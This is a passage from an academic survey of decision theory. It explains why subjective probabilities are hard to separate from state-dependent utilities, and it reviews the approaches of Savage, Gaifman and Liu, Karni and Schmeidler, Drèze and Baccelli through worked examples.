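Many of the impossible acts come from Savage's assumption that for every prize there is an act that yields it in every state. He does not list this among his postulates, but his derivation of utilities depends on it. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that it causes trouble even in Savage's own examples. Besides the six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, the theory needs an act that lets the person on the beach with a tennis racket enjoy a swim. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, they add a traveller who would have to arrive by plane even if the flight had been cancelled. The theory requires the agent to imagine these impossible cases and also to weigh them against real possibilities.

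Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. Savage's derivation of probabilities requires only two. Once the probabilities are known, we can assign utilities to other acts by comparing them with bets on the two constant prizes. Let the better prize have a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. If the cook is indifferent between breaking the sixth egg into the bowl and a bet that gives the better prize with probability 0.7 and the worse prize otherwise, then breaking the egg into the bowl has a utility of 0.7.

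A prize available only in some states can get a utility in a similar way. Suppose the cook thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the egg is good. He is offered a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and the worse constant prize if it is rotten, and he finds this exactly as attractive as a bet that yields the better constant prize with probability 0.6. The omelet then has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and he never has to imagine making it with a rotten egg. The result covers only acts with finitely many possible prizes, but Gaifman and Liu consider this enough for the decisions people actually face.

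They also discuss replacing each prize with a sum of money that the agent values equally. They reject this because much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate prizes other than money and goods. In Aumann's case, the replacement would also bring back the original problem, since the value of money depends on whether the wife lives.

Gaifman and Liu's result removes many of the impossible acts, but it does not help identify beliefs. The probabilities still come from bets on two constant prizes, and the calculation still assumes that the difference in value between those prizes is the same in every state. For the downhearted husband, the two prizes could be $100 and $0, both available whether his wife lives or dies. He would bet as before, and an observer would again infer a probability of 1/3 for her death.

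The observer would again infer that the devastated husband gives his wife's death a probability of 0, because Gaifman and Liu follow Savage in giving null events a probability of zero. Their method assigns utilities only to "feasible" prizes, those that some act yields on a non-null event, and they call the others "a pathological curiosity". For this husband, "$50 and she has died" would not be feasible, although he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

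Still, finding two suitable prizes is easier than finding a constant act for every prize. Savage had already noticed that two truly constant prizes would be enough to prevent errors in the probabilities. The downhearted husband might care about a charity abroad just as much whether or not his wife lives. If the prizes in his bets were donations to that charity instead of money for himself, an observer would infer the correct probability of 1/2. But an observer who saw both sets of bets could not tell whether the donations or the dollars kept their value.

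## Ways to separate probability from utility

Some decision theorists see no need to separate the two. Let W(x, s) be the product of probability and utility for prize x in state s, which an agent's choices do determine. The sum

Σ W(f(s), s), over all states s,

then ranks every act f as the agent does. Wakker and Zank hold that only these products are meaningful and that factoring them into probabilities and utilities "has little significance".

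On their account, even learning from evidence doesn't require a separate probability. If the trader with three possible exchange rates learns that s1 has not occurred, she drops the s1 term from the sum and keeps the other two. An observer who had attributed the dollar probabilities to her would now give s2 and s3 a probability of 1/2 each, while one who had attributed the yen probabilities to her would give them 6/11 and 5/11. With the matching utilities, both observers would still predict the same choices.

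The decision theorist Robert Nau argues that statistics and economics need only people's betting rates for money, which mix belief with the value of money. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, Nau says that a "true probability" makes sense only as a primitive concept, which people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

An economist can also pick one of the candidate sets of probabilities for its usefulness. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, choose the set for which a small extra sum of money has the same utility in every state. Suppose a woman thinks she is as likely to fall ill as to stay well, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if she is ill. The chosen probabilities are 1/3 for illness and 2/3 for health. She is offered shares in an asset that gains $3 if she falls ill and loses $2 if she stays well. By her own probabilities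 the asset gains 50 cents on average, but she will not buy any shares, because the gain comes when money is worth less to her. By the chosen probabilities it loses 33 cents on average, which predicts her refusal. The chosen probabilities may change with her wealth, and Karni and Schmeidler do not claim that they represent her beliefs.

Baccelli replies that this approach replaces learning what someone believes with predicting what they will do. Mrs Smith wants to know her chances of surviving the operation, and a correct forecast of her husband's bets would not help her. The predictions can also be wrong. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, an insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a policyholder may predict their present choices correctly but misjudge how new information will change those choices. The insurer might then offer a policy that the policyholder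 willingly accepts but that gives them too little reason to take care.

The statistician Morris DeGroot avoided the problem by taking "at least as likely as" to be a primitive relation between events, instead of defining it through preferences between bets. If the trader judges the three exchange rates equally likely, each has a probability of 1/3, whatever a dollar or a yen is worth to her. The disadvantage is that nothing connects this judgement to her choices, and one reason for using bets was to find the beliefs a person is prepared to act on.

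### Comparing prizes across states

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) still starts from preferences but uses more of them. The agent ranks acts, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state, and also ranks prize-state lotteries, which are imagined lotteries with stated chances that determine both the prize and the state.

Their example is a football fan deciding whether to watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. If a forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of rain, going to the stadium becomes a lottery with a 15 per cent chance of "stadium and rain" and an 85 per cent chance of "stadium and sunshine". Staying at home becomes a similar lottery. Before hearing the forecast, the fan can say which lottery he would prefer under it. The theory also requires him to compare lotteries with different chances of rain,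 and even "stadium and rain" for certain with "television and sunshine" for certain.

If both rankings satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, the ranking of acts yields the function W and the ranking of prize-state lotteries yields a utility V(x, s). The chances in these lotteries are given, so V does not include the agent's own probabilities.

A consistency axiom connects the two rankings. Take two prize-state lotteries that give each state the same positive chance and differ only in what they pay in state s. Unless s is null, the agent must rank the two corresponding acts in the same order. Within that state, W and V therefore represent the same preferences over lotteries, and two such utilities can differ only in scale and zero point:

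W(x, s) = a(s) · V(x, s) + c(s), with a(s) greater than 0.

The constants c(s) add the same amount to every act, so they do not affect the ranking. The agent ranks acts by Σ a(s) · V(f(s), s), and dividing the weights by their total gives the probabilities:

p(s) = a(s) / Σ a(t), summing over all states t.

Rescaling the utilities no longer produces a rival pair of probabilities and utilities, because doubling the utilities in one state and leaving the others unchanged also changes how "$1 in s1" compares with "$1 in s2", which the agent has already ranked. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave a simplified version of this theorem in 1990.

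The method can distinguish the New York trader from the Osaka trader, even though they make the same bets. For both, W($1, s) is the same in every state, say 1. Suppose that receiving nothing has a utility of 0 in every state. The New York trader is indifferent between "$1 in s1" and "$1 in s2". The Osaka trader finds "$1 in s1" as good as an 80 per cent chance of "$1 in s2" and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, so a dollar is worth 100 to her in s1 and 125 in s2.

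| Trader | V($1, s1) | V($1, s2) | V($1, s3) | Weights a(s) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Osaka | 100 | 125 | 150 | 1/100, 1/125, 1/150 | 15/37, 12/37, 10/37 |

If the observer offered only dollar prizes, Anscombe and Aumann's method would assign the Osaka trader probabilities of 1/3. In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin argue that when the two methods differ, as they do here, Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities are the ones that represent the agent's beliefs, even if the agent's preferences are state-independent.

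A less demanding version, in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983), uses only the preferences the agent would have under one hypothetical distribution over the states, but it does not determine her probabilities. Karni and Mongin object that the observer's choice of distribution is arbitrary and that the inferred probability may depend on it. The axioms do not connect the agent's preferences under one hypothetical distribution to her preferences under another.

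Karni and Schmeidler's method also helps interpret null events. If an agent doesn't care what acts pay in a state, but prefers some prizes to others when she imagines being in it, her probability for the state is zero. The devastated husband, however, would say that $100 and nothing are equally worthless to him if his wife has died, so his indifference between bets is no evidence that he expects her to live. In such cases the method doesn't determine the probability of the state, only the relative probabilities of the others. Karni and Schmeidler returned to the theorem in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) and showed that their axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for a representation of this kind.

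### Choices that nobody can face

One objection is that nobody can choose between states. The trader can choose between bets on the exchange rate, but no one can offer her a choice between a dollar when it is worth ¥100 and a dollar when it is worth ¥125.

How serious this is depends on which lotteries are compared. Baccelli points out that if two prize-state lotteries both give the states the chances that the agent actually believes, the choice between them is an ordinary choice between acts. If they share some other set of chances, we can still learn from her preference what she would choose if she believed those chances. But if the chances differ between the two lotteries, she would have to act on two conflicting beliefs at once. Baccelli calls these "impossible choices", and the method requires them. Unlike Savage's impossible acts, each prize-state lottery describes something that could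 happen.

Karni and Schmeidler admitted that it is hard to imagine facing such a choice, but they thought the comparisons were conceivable because people make similar ones. For example, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes the chances of dying on the journey, and so chooses between two lotteries that give the same states different probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler added that critics had made the same complaint about Savage's constant acts. Karni and Mongin later pursued this parallel, asking whether ordinary preferences really escape the criticisms made of hypothetical ones.

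Baccelli defends the use of evidence other than choices as necessary when the agent maximises expected utility and cannot influence the states, because the rival probability–utility pairs then predict the same choices. Savage's own solution also goes beyond choices. It assumes that utility is state-independent, which means assuming that the agent would be indifferent between "$1 in s1" and "$1 in s2", a preference that no choice could reveal. Karni and Schmeidler at least ask the agent about such preferences instead of assuming them.

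The answers are still hard to check because the consistency axiom compares them with ordinary choices only within each state. If the Osaka trader misreported how a dollar in s1 compares with a dollar in s2, she would still satisfy the axiom, and the observer would infer the wrong probabilities. In this respect, her answers are no better supported than a direct statement of her beliefs.

### Agents who can influence the state

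Drèze looked for the missing evidence in situations where people can affect what happens. Economists call this moral hazard and usually treat it as a nuisance. Baccelli explains why with Drèze's example of an observer who wants to know how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. If the observer offers the archer $100 for missing, the archer can miss on purpose, so his eagerness to accept is weak evidence of his skill.

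But an agent's influence also shows in his choices. Suppose the archer thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of hitting if he tries to hit, and a 10 per cent chance if he tries to miss. A coin toss will decide whether he gets $100 for a hit or $100 for a miss. If he sees the result of the toss before he shoots, he can aim accordingly, and his chance of winning is (0.8 + 0.9)/2, or 85 per cent. If the toss comes after the shot, his chance is 50 per cent however he aims. He therefore prefers an early toss. Someone with no influence over the shot would have an even chance either way, and would not care about the timing. Anscombe and Aumann had assumed that agents never care about it. Drèze dropped that assumption and took a preference for early tosses as a sign that the agent believes he can affect the state.

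The probability the agent uses now depends on the act, because he will aim differently for different prizes. If he uses the probability p_f when he faces act f, the act's value is

Σ p_f(s) · u(f(s)).

Baccelli gives a simple condition under which this rules out rescaling. In a rival representation, each state's utility is divided by some positive number y(s), and each probability p_i(s) is multiplied by it. The new probabilities must still sum to 1, so

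Σ p_i(s) · y(s) = 1

for every probability vector p_i that the agent uses. Setting every y(s) to 1 always works, but leaves everything as it was. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has only one probability vector and so gives only one equation, which has many other solutions if there are at least two states. The archer gives two:

0.8 · y(hit) + 0.2 · y(miss) = 1

0.1 · y(hit) + 0.9 · y(miss) = 1

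Subtracting one from the other shows that y(hit) and y(miss) are equal, so both are 1. In general, no rescaling is possible if the agent uses as many linearly independent probability vectors as there are states. (Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.)

Baccelli gives one set of three vectors that meets the condition and another that does not.

| Vector | Meets the condition | Does not meet it | Rival to the set that does not |
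|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| p2 | 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| p3 | 3/10, 1/10, 3/5 | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

In the set that fails, s3 is always three times as likely as s1. The agent can make s2 more or less likely, but cannot change how the remaining probability divides between s1 and s3. An observer can therefore suppose that s1 and s3 are equally likely, halve the utilities in s1 and multiply those in s3 by 3/2, without changing the value of any act. The probability of s2 is the same in both representations, so the agent's choices identify the probability he can influence, but not how the rest divides between s1 and s3.

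The result rests on strong assumptions. Utility may vary with the state, but it must vary in the same way for every act, since otherwise an observer could rescale the utilities separately for each act. Using his influence must not lower the agent's utility, or must lower it by the same amount however he uses it, so the result does not cover an archer who finds it tiring to aim well. Baccelli also assumes that there is a best and a worst act, that the agent uses finitely many probability vectors and that each gives every state a positive probability. These assumptions exclude an archer who is so upset by missing that no prize matters to him afterward.

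Even where it works, the method does not help with the husband, who has no influence on the operation, or the trader, who cannot affect the exchange rate.

### Beliefs that are not a single probability

Baccelli's argument uses only the fact that the probability changes with the act, which can happen even when the agent has no influence over the state. In the maxmin model, for example, an agent has a set of probabilities and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Suppose there are two states, s1 and s2, and an agent who can't influence which one occurs thinks the probability of s1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. She uses 0.4 for s1 when she bets on s1 and 0.6 when she bets on s2. The vectors (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are linearly independent, so no rescaling is possible.

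We can tell from her caution which prize has the same utility in every state. An act with constant utility is safe for her because its expected utility is the same under every probability in her set. If the New York trader were cautious in this way, she would treat a fixed sum in dollars as safe, and a cautious Osaka trader would treat a fixed sum in yen as safe. If their sets of probabilities were varied enough, they would no longer make the same bets.

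Baccelli concludes that both prevailing views are wrong. Nau held that the problem affects every model of belief equally, while Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held that only an agent's influence over the states could solve it. Drèze's model does not show that the agent has such influence. The archer in his example picks, from a set of probabilities, the one that gives the highest expected utility. An optimist who cannot affect the states, but always expects the most favourable probability in the set to be the right one, would make the same choices.

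This argument is of limited help in inferring beliefs from choices. It needs the same assumptions as before, including the one about utilities that depend on the act. It also doesn't help infer the beliefs of agents who maximise expected utility with a single probability, whom many theorists regard as the model of rationality. Baccelli adds that a set of probabilities inferred from cautious choices probably reflects a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief. An agent who thinks s1 has a probability of exactly 1/2, but dislikes uncertainty, might bet like one who thinks the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

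### Actions and constant-utility bets

Karni later developed a theory that uses only choices and describes a person's actions explicitly. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the person is uncertain about "effects", such as their future state of health, which their actions can make more or less likely. Bets pay money depending on the effect. Before choosing an action and a bet, the person may receive information. For instance, someone might have a cholesterol test and then decide whether to diet and exercise and what health insurance to buy. The person ranks complete plans, which specify an action and a bet for each possible test result.

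An observer can use these plans to look for a "constant utility bet", whose payments exactly offset the effects, so that the person is equally well off whichever occurs. Suppose an insurance policy fully compensated someone for a heart attack. Exercise would then matter to them only for the effort it takes, and a bad test result would not make it more worthwhile. If the policy compensated them only partly, a bad result would give them more reason to exercise. An observer can therefore recognise a constant utility bet by checking that information does not change how strongly the person prefers one action to another.

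The payments in a constant utility bet usually differ between effects, and the person's choices determine them. Once the observer has found such bets, the theory yields a unique set of probabilities for each action, both before and after the person receives information. The theory requires that, for a given effect, how strongly the person prefers one sum to another does not depend on the action or the information.

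The method works only if a constant utility bet exists. A large enough payment might make up for a heart attack that someone survives, but perhaps no sum would compensate the husband for his wife's death. The trader's case is harder still, because nothing she does affects the exchange rate.
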